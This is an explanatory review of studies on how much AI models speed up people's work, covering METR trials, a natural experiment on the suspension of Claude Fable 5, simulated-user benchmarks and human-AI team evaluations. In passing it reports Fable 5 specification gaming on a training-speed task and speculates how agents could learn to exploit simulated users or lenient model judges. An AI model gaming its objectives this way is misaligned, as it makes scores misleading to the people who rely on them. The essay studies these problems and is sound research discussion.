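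The engineer in the worked model, who wrote four documents and four pull requests a day before AI, had an uplift of 1.33 on the old tasks, 1.5 on the new ones and 1.41 in value. The uplift in value has to fall between the other two. With AI, the engineer could do the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, which would produce 1.33 times the value. Choosing a better mix can only increase that. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, or 1.5 times as long. But the engineer could produce equal value in less time by going back to more documents and fewer pull requests, so the uplift in value can't be more than 1.5.

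Economists make this argument about price indices. The cost of living rises by less than the price of what people bought last year, because people switch to goods that have become relatively cheap.

The table shows which measure each result is closest to, beside what models of the time could do alone.

| Result | Autonomous performance | Uplift | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early-2025 trial | Horizon of about 1 hour | 0.84 | Old tasks |
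| METR's follow-up | Horizons of about 3 to 6 hours | 1.04 and 1.22 | Old tasks, without many that gain most |
| CORE-Bench trial | 97.4% on the benchmark | 2.11 | A single kind of task |
| METR's survey, speed | Horizons up to about 12 hours | 3 | New tasks |
| METR's survey, value | Horizons up to about 12 hours | 1.4 to 2 | Value, as people perceive it |

The classification is approximate. METR thinks the tasks in its trials were between old and new, since developers chose them knowing they might be allowed to use AI. But in the early-2025 trial, AI didn't seem to change which tasks they took on, so the three measures probably had similar values. By the follow-up, some developers said they had started choosing work that suited agents.

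The survey's figures of 3 for speed and at most 2 for value are in the expected order, though METR had expected a larger gap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else that week, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 3.9, although the website may add very little to the academic's research. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its authors started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. It points out that the author would have built some earlier if they had been worth much.

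Estimates that start from old tasks can be too high as well. Tamkin and McCrory calculated in 2025 that Claude would raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people used it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, or a factor of five. The gain is then 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 0.17. METR suspects this estimate is too high because the fivefold saving comes from the particular requests people made to Claude. Someone whose job includes writing memos probably asks for help with the memos AI handles best and writes the others without it.

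Of these measures, the Anthropic assessment is closest to value, because the company's researchers are trying to produce better models, but it covers the combined output of people, agents and computing power. A researcher who became four times as productive might raise that output by much less while waiting for experiments to run.

The usual order of the three measures also depends on people knowing where AI helps. Suppose AI halves the time the engineer needs for pull requests but makes each document take 1.25 hours instead of one. The uplift on the old tasks is 8/7, or 1.14. If the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents and spends seven hours a day on them, they finish 5.6 documents and two pull requests. The same work would have taken 7.6 hours without AI, so the uplift on the new tasks is only 0.95. By the same measure of value as before, the uplift in value is 0.84,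 so the engineer would have been better off without AI. METR's first group of developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed badly enough that such a mistake is possible.

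## Whether higher-scoring models help people more

To find out whether a better model helps people more, a study should give everyone AI and vary only the model. Recruiting may also be easier. The developers who refused to join METR's follow-up trial didn't want to work without AI, and fewer people would probably object to using an older model.

In *The RealHumanEval*, a study that predates today's coding agents, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people write code with help from seven language models. The models either completed code as people typed or answered questions in a chat. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, and the models included CodeLlama and GPT-3.5. In both autocomplete and chat, people were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks,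 but their gains weren't proportional to the gaps in scores. These models often failed at short programming problems, so a better model had plenty of room to help.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites a later randomized study by Merali, which found that each year of model progress cut the time people needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks by about 8%. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that agents can do alone, more than tripled each year at their original growth rate. If both figures are right, people's speed rose far more slowly than agents' time horizons.

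In both studies, the researchers chose the tasks. Hua's own study covers work that developers chose for themselves.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it, and customers couldn't use it again until July 1. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment, since the same people kept working on their projects but didn't choose when they lost the stronger model.

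The data are public GitHub pull requests whose descriptions name the Claude model that helped write them. Hua's main measure is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merged (added to the project) within seven days.

Much of Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Fable 5 in merge rates came from who used each model and in which projects. Over seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

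Hua estimated the effect of access with a difference-in-differences design, as Chen and Stratton did for firms. For example, if the merge rate among Fable 5's users fell from 94% to 91% when they lost the model, while other developers' rate fell from 92% to 91%, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a drop of two percentage points.

Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The statistical model is:

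Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if the developer merged the pull request within seven days and 0 otherwise. α is the developer's usual merge rate, γ is the effect of the calendar day on everyone, and ε is whatever the model doesn't explain. The three P terms apply only to Fable 5's users. P₀ marks pull requests from before the release, P₁ those from the first three days of access, and P₃ those from the two weeks after access returned. Each β measures how much the merge rate in its period differs from the rate during the suspension, after allowing for changes in the other group. The effect of access is the average of the coefficients for the two periods with Fable 5, (β₁ + β₃)/2.

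This came to 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Access to Fable 5 may have made no difference to the merge rate, and probably didn't raise it by more than about four points.

β₀ provides a check on the method. Nobody had Fable 5 before the release or during the suspension, so β₀ should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That is consistent with zero, but it is also larger than the effect of access, so ordinary drift between the two groups could easily hide a small benefit. Hua tried many other versions of the analysis, with different weights, samples and definitions of the merge rate. The estimates ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points, and only one was statistically significant.

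The group with access to Fable 5 also didn't always use it. In the first three days, 82% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, but only 27% did after it returned. Until July 7, subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on it, and Anthropic had just released another model, Claude Sonnet 5. Adjusting for actual use roughly doubles the estimate, to 2.7 points per pull request written with Fable 5, but also widens the interval, to between −2.6 and +8.0.

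### Five upgrades

Hua also compared developers' merge rates in the week before and the week after they switched to a newly released model. This analysis covers 1,208 developers, 15,442 pull requests and five upgrades.

| Upgrade | SWE-Bench Pro score | Change in merge rate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4% to 64.3% | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3% to 69.2% | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
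| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2% to 79.2% | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2% to 89.9% | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2% to 81.3% | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |

The combined change was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). None of the five changes was statistically significant, and the largest gain in benchmark score came with one of the largest falls in the merge rate.

The new models probably didn't make developers' work worse, since developers who kept their old model also merged a slightly smaller share after these releases. A fault in Claude Code affected both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for several days in April, which may explain part of the fall in the first row. Across these upgrades and the earlier one from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, although the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. These data therefore can't rule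 out a 10% increase in a developer's weekly output, which would be valuable.

### How much the merge rate can show

Fable 5's users were already merging about 92% of their pull requests during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about eight points.

This makes a benefit of 1.4 points look less trivial. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed 20.0% of tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so Fable 5 failed about a third fewer. If using Fable 5 had also cut the 8% of pull requests that went unmerged by a third, the merge rate for that work would have risen by nearly three points. Developers with access used it for only about half their pull requests, so access would have raised their overall rate by about 1.5 points, which is close to Hua's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the suspension weak evidence against the benchmark.

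The upgrades are stronger evidence. They cut benchmark failures by 14% to 51%. Before switching, developers left about 5% of their pull requests unmerged, so cutting that share by even 14% would have raised the merge rate by 0.7 points. Hua's combined interval excludes a gain that large, since its upper limit is 0.2 points. However, the limit rises to 0.9 points after subtracting the change among developers who kept their old model, so the adjusted interval doesn't exclude it.

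Hua also looked at outcomes with more room to improve. Developers merged about three quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and neither the suspension nor the upgrades changed that share significantly. In the upgrade analysis, 19% of pull requests that ran automated checks failed at least one. A 14% reduction would have lowered this by about 2.6 percentage points, but the measured change was +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.0). The newer models, at least in their first week, don't seem to have reduced these failures as much as they reduced benchmark failures.

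Merges are harder to interpret. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, developers merged their own work in 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. The typical merge came less than half an hour after the developer opened the pull request. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, which is useful to know, but it is weak evidence of the code's quality. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers often send code back, so a better model might make more difference there.

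Merge counts also don't measure how long the work took. If a developer corrects Opus 4.8 five times before opening one pull request and corrects Fable 5 once before opening another, each counts as one merge. Difficulty is just as hard to measure, because a one-line fix to a rare timing bug can be harder than a new settings page even if the two descriptions are equally long. Hua concludes that people didn't give the newer models harder work, based on developers' descriptions being about as long after the upgrades and mentioning about as many files.

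The sample is also unusual, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 credited Claude in any of them. These developers opened about five pull requests a day with or without access to Fable 5, which suggests losing it didn't slow them down much. Hua can't tell which agent they used for most of that work, or whether they used one at all.

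As Hua acknowledges, people who switched models also got a different speed and different usage limits, so the study did not isolate the effect of coding ability. A slower model or a tighter limit could offset some of the benefit to a person without lowering the model's benchmark scores.

The claim in Hua's title that higher-scoring models "did not get more work done" is a little too strong. In the study, developers accepted about the same share of their own AI-assisted work, and there was no clear change in how much they finished.

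### Eight hours on one script

METR's November pilot, in which people tried to speed up one training script, found a much clearer difference between models. METR randomly assigned people Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to match the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

This ratio compares two kinds of assisted work, so it can't be compared directly with uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2 on this task, Fable 5 would give about 2.2. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, with an uplift of 0.5, Fable 5 would raise that to 0.9, which is still slower than working without AI.

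The 1.8 figure compares how long the two groups took to reach the same result, not how fast their final scripts ran. Suppose a script initially takes 60 minutes to run, and the Opus 4.6 group cuts that to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. The Fable 5 group reaches 20 minutes in 4.4 hours but then finds few further improvements and finishes at 18. Its speedup is 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4), even though its final script takes only 10% less time to run. A team that needed the script to run in under half an hour might have reached that target within a few hours with either model, and would hardly notice the difference.

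METR counted hours of active human work. That suits a measure of how much a model helps a person, but it favors a slower model if that model can do more while the person is away. Someone with a deadline that evening would also care about waiting time.

Part of the difference may not depend on people. The LessWrong essay *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without human help on a similar problem, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. Fable 5 did best, but there was also some specification gaming, meaning that the letter of a goal was met in a way its author didn't intend. A person working with the agent could reject such tricks, although finding them takes time.

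METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. A single task also can't show how far the result would apply to debugging, writing or analysis.

### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Work | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models available by 2024 | Assigned programming tasks | Productivity | Higher-scoring models helped more, but not in proportion |
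| Fable 5 and mainly Opus 4.8 | Developers' own projects | Share of pull requests merged in seven days | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Five upgrades of Claude models | Developers' own projects | Share of pull requests merged in seven days | −0.9 points, not significant |
| Six upgrades of Claude models | Developers' own projects | Pull requests merged per week | +2.4%, not significant |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | One training script | Working hours needed for an equally good result | 1.8 times as fast |

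METR's two models were much further apart on SWE-Bench Pro than the two in Hua's suspension study. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.6, which scores 53.4%, by 26.6 points, and leads Opus 4.8 by 10.8. If each extra point multiplied people's speed by the same amount, the smaller lead would give a speedup on METR's task of 1.8^(10.8/26.6), or about 1.27. Mozannar and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust any such conversion, but it gives some idea of the effect Hua might have been looking for.

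The outcomes also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. A merge rate can't go above 100%, and people usually stop improving code once it is good enough to merge. A running time can nearly always be shorter, so a better model's advantage has more chances to appear. If both groups meet the half-hour target for the script, the success rate is 100% for both models, which hides any difference in how long the groups took.

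Everyday work may also be too easy to show differences between recent models. Hua suspects this is the main reason merging didn't rise, and cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check and where mistakes did little harm.

METR's time-horizon curve suggests that a higher-scoring model could improve much more on long tasks than on short ones. If the curve's slope is like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, an agent's chance of success is roughly h/(h + t), where h is its horizon and t is the length of the task. Doubling the horizon from 12 hours to 24 then raises success from 96% to 98% on half-hour tasks, but from 33% to 50% on 24-hour tasks. On the short tasks, the person would still have to brief the agent and review its work, so the maximum uplift would barely change.

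In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a similar opinion of the latest models: Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth using when a task is difficult, complex or long.

Hua and METR could both be right about the same developer. Suppose hard optimization takes up a tenth of the developer's week and goes 1.27 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8, while the two models are equally helpful with everything else. The week's work would take about 2% less time. Hua's data couldn't distinguish a gain that small from zero, but the developer would notice the speedup on days spent optimizing.

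This would change if people began giving stronger models harder work. In a study of the first week after an upgrade, people have little time to find out what else the new model can do.

METR's comparison is easier to interpret because it assigned the better model at random. The developers in Hua's upgrade analysis chose when to switch. In the week after they switched, they opened 74.5% of their pull requests in their own repositories, up from 64.3%, so the work was not quite the same. The suspension avoids this problem when measuring the effect of losing Fable 5, but not the effect of regaining it, because developers could then choose which tasks to use it for. Random assignment doesn't show whether METR's task resembles most people's work, however.

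A trial could combine the advantages of both by randomly assigning an older or a newer model to each of a developer's own tasks and recording the working time. In METR's follow-up, some developers held back tasks they might have had to do without AI, and developers in this trial might hold back the tasks that most need the newer model. They would have less reason to, though, because at worst they would get a model they were using a few months earlier. The trial could also let developers improve their work beyond the minimum needed to merge it, and have reviewers compare the results without knowing which model was used.

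## Tests that include a person

A trial that randomly assigned old and new models to developers' own tasks could take months, and by then the models would be out of date. Testers can include a person more quickly by using a simulated user, recruiting people to work on fixed tasks, or studying records of people using AI in their own work.

| Design | What it can show | Cost | How it usually fails |
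|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | How agents handle missing information and feedback on identical tasks | Mostly model use, so thousands of runs are affordable | The simulator doesn't behave like a person |
| Recruited people | How much people gain from AI on the chosen tasks | Hours of skilled work for every model | Few participants, and tasks unlike their own work |
| Records of real use | What people ask for, accept and redo | Low for a company that already runs the product | People choose which tasks to give each model |

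In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest testing in stages. Developers would screen every model with autonomous tests, use simulated users while improving an agent, and bring in real participants when a system is close to release.

### How a simulated user works

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with both simulated and real users on planning trips, writing related-work sections of papers, and analyzing tables of data.

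For each simulated task, the researchers prepared facts that only the simulated user can see. In the travel task, these include the budget and any special requests about accommodation. For the related-work task, they took three to nine hints from a published paper, such as which subheadings and citations to include.

GPT-4o plays the user. When the shared document changes or the agent sends a message, GPT-4o reads the task, the hidden facts and the conversation so far. It then answers a question, volunteers feedback, edits the work, does nothing or ends the session. An agent can therefore learn the budget by asking before it books anything. Otherwise, it may find out only when the user objects to a hotel.

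Shao and colleagues then had 99 people work with one of the agents, also built on GPT-4o, in 150 sessions. The table shows how often that agent produced a finished result and how often people preferred the joint result to one the agent made alone.

| Task | Finished alone | Finished with simulated user | Finished with real person | Joint result preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 87% | 74% | 100% | 86% |
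| Related work | 96% | 97% | 100% | 66% |
| Tabular analysis | 99% | 89% | 100% | 74% |

The simulation made collaboration look worse than it was. Simulated sessions stopped after 30 steps, and many ran out of steps because the agent ignored messages or repeated itself. Real people made sure the work got done. Among finished travel plans, working with the simulated user raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.67. But if unfinished plans count as zero, it lowered the average from 0.52 to 0.49, so a tester with only the simulation might have concluded that collaboration didn't help. The preference figures may be somewhat too high, though, because the people judging the joint results had helped to make them.

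### Patience, vagueness and error

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated and real users. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and 451 real people and 31 simulators played the customer on the same 165 tasks. The table gives the share of messages with each feature.

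| Feature of the message | Real people | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators were also less vague than people. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator tends to supply a full name, an email address and an order number at once. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators more often politely tried another approach.

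The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Stronger models weren't reliably more realistic simulators, and prompting didn't easily solve the problem either. In a small experiment, instructions based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more lifelike in some ways but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Real people score 92.7 when compared with each other.

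The size and direction of the error vary, so a tester can't correct every simulated result by subtracting 14 points. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. With people in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably due to chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task still fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

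The simulation also matched some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

Neither study covers coding or research, where users know more and sessions last longer. People found SWE-Together's simulated user hard to distinguish from a real one, but that is limited evidence that real users would get the same results. In *Collaborative Gym*, people who tried to pick out the simulated session were right only 56.9% of the time, yet real users finished far more travel plans than simulated ones did.

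### How agents could exploit a simulator

A simulator's flaws matter more once developers use it to train agents, because an agent can learn to exploit them. If the simulated user never gets impatient, asking ten questions before every task is a good strategy. With a scripted user that responds to keywords, like ClarEval's, an agent could learn to pack every likely keyword into one long question. If the simulator also rates the agent, the agent could learn to please a lenient judge. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. None of these studies tested these predictions about what agents would learn in training.

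More realistic simulators would help. Dong and colleagues suggest basing their instructions on professional developers' actual expectations, and Wang and colleagues propose building them from developers' GitHub histories. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to check it.

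*CentaurBench* uses a weaker model in place of a human worker. On each of its seven tasks, the model being tested either does the work itself or writes guidance for the weaker model. The model that did best alone lost at giving guidance on five tasks. On average, only one model's guidance led to better work than no guidance. This supports the view that doing a task and helping with it are different abilities. But a person can ignore bad advice or ask what it means, and a weak model may do neither. The results were also judged by a panel of models.

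### Forty-five people and tasks that need both parties

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) recruited people for coding tasks designed to be too hard for an agent alone and too slow for a person alone. They started with ordinary programming problems. To make these harder for agents, they added vague requirements, diagrams that contain part of the specification, old code with little documentation, and business rules. To slow people down, they added repetitive code and unfamiliar programming tools, and set a one-hour limit. They kept a task template only if a standard agent passed at most one of 20 versions and each of several leading models passed at most one of another ten.

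The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks with GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, and two without AI.

| Who did the task | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Agent, with a researcher fixing only procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
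| Person and agent | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

The near-zero score for agents reflects the choice of tasks, because the researchers had discarded the templates that agents could solve. The improvement from 18.89% to 31.11%, or from 17 to 28 passes in 90 attempts, is more informative and is statistically significant. Most of it came from the medium and hard tasks. The agent also contributed ideas, and 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

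On these tasks, the AI scored almost zero working alone, but people did substantially better with its help. This result doesn't establish how common such tasks are in real work, which changes with each model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agents may eventually solve some of these tasks alone. Sonnet 4 is from 2025, so many of the tasks may no longer need a person.

### Measuring the team for every model

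CentaurEval takes its name from *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, in which Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) define a centaur evaluation as a test in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so testing AI alone steers development towards replacing people. Including people would also let testers measure qualities such as helpfulness directly and set harder, more realistic tasks.

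The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, expresses a team's performance as

Y = f(K, L)

The quality of the result is Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. A full evaluation measures f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for both. It also measures how much Y rises with another minute of human time. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time alone, 70% with ten minutes of help and 74% with twenty, the first ten minutes add an average of two percentage points each and the next ten add 0.4 each, so a busy person would usually stop after ten. CentaurEval measures the first three quantities but not the gain per extra minute, because it didn't vary how much time people spent helping the agent.

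One proposal is to time people again whenever a leading model comes out. Engineers would do about 50 one-hour tasks with AI. This would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for specialists. Each round would need new engineers, since anyone who had seen a task would do it faster. The times without AI would come from old records, such as METR's, because few engineers now want to work without it.

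That budget would allow only a rough estimate. If engineers' times on the same task typically differ from the average by a factor of two, 50 timings per model can reliably distinguish two models only when one makes people at least 30% faster than the other. Detecting an improvement of 8%, the yearly gain in the Merali study that Hua cites, would take more than 500 timings per model. The old records are also a problem because agents can now do most of those tasks alone. Developers may train models on similar tasks too, which would make the gain look larger than it is in ordinary work.

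Testers don't need to measure unaided times if they compare each model with an earlier one, as METR did in its pilot with a single script. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes a larger experiment that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of compute. It attributes about 56% of the yearly reduction in working time to larger training runs. Better algorithms and people learning to use the models contribute to the other 44%.

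### Records of real use

Records of real use are much larger than any experiment. Wang and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more than 400 million accept-or-reject decisions a day to improve its suggestions. Cursor found that when to suggest something mattered as much as what to suggest. Wang and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, which collects developers' preferences between models in their normal editor. Its rankings differ substantially from those of standard benchmarks.

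However, people give different models different work. Suppose an old model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, and a new model on 95% and 45%. If people give the old model 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, it succeeds 78% of the time. If they trust the new model with 50 of each, it succeeds 70% of the time, although it is better at both kinds of request. Kulveit and colleagues point out that long tasks in usage records also reflect the user's skill, since users pick suitable tasks, correct the output and solve some parts themselves.

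A company can remove much of this bias by randomly assigning each user one of two models. It would still need to find out whether the work users accepted was any good.

### Human-centered or autonomous tests

Wang and colleagues argue that research on coding agents should aim at usefulness to people instead of ever more autonomy. They answer several objections.

One objection is that interaction is only a "temporary workaround for immature models". Wang and colleagues reply that people and agents together discover ways of working that neither would find alone. CentaurEval gives both sides some support, since its participants adopted new approaches from the agent and its designers expect some of the tasks to stop needing a person.

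A related objection is that AI will soon take over coding, so studying how people work with it is a waste of effort. Wang and colleagues expect people to move from writing code to specifying and judging it, because many decisions depend on personal taste or on facts that only one person knows. They also point to the growing number of tools that assist developers, but this is weak evidence about the long run, since such tools would also be popular during a transition to full automation. The argument about private knowledge is stronger, though it doesn't imply that the remaining decisions will take up much of anyone's time.

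The most practical objection to testing with people is cost. Wang and colleagues propose simulated users, preferences gathered during normal use, and automatic measures of how complex or readable code is. These are cheap, but the results on τ-bench show that simulated users can give misleading results, so some spending on real people seems unavoidable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing the cost through common platforms. They also note that tests of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon already assess the person and the AI as a team.

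Some researchers say that capabilities should come first and that product designers can handle interaction later. Wang and colleagues respond that better collaborators "will not emerge for free", citing ChatGPT, which became far more useful than GPT-3 after training on human preferences. But collaboration does seem to improve somewhat as capabilities do. In SWE-Together, the agents with the highest success rates generally needed the fewest corrections. The gains may be smaller for abilities that pass/fail scoring discourages, such as admitting to being stuck.

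Autonomous tests are still worth running. They are quick and cheap, and another laboratory can repeat them exactly, whereas a person who has done a task once is no longer new to it. Some agents will also work with nobody available to help. Kulveit and colleagues, who want more tests with people, say that a self-driving car certainly needs testing on its own. An employer or government that wants to know which jobs AI could take over also needs to know what AI can do without a person, which a team's score doesn't show.

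### What to report beside a success rate

A tester could add the following measurements by recruiting people for a small, representative subset of an autonomous test.

| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Quality and time for the person alone, the agent alone and both together | Shows whether the agent helps and whether the person adds anything |
| Human minutes spent briefing, waiting, correcting and reviewing | Limits the possible uplift, even for a perfect agent |
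| Human minutes needed to repair a failed attempt | Separates useful failures from worthless ones |
| Share of accepted results that contain a serious error | Catches time savings that come from careless checking |
| Questions and handovers, and how many were necessary | Separates good judgment about when to stop from constant interruption |
| Model, scaffold, effort setting, running time and price | Lets readers compare agents at a speed they would actually use |
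| Participants' experience with the task and the project | Shows whose work the results are likely to apply to |

For an agent that passes 70% of its tests, such a report might also show that engineers new to the project took 60 minutes per task without the agent and 35 with it, including 15 minutes of review. It might show that failed attempts took 25 minutes to repair, and that 4% of the accepted results contained a serious error, compared with 3% when people worked alone. If the tester used a simulated user for the remaining tasks, the report should also give the agent's success rates with simulated and real users on the tasks that both kinds of user attempted.
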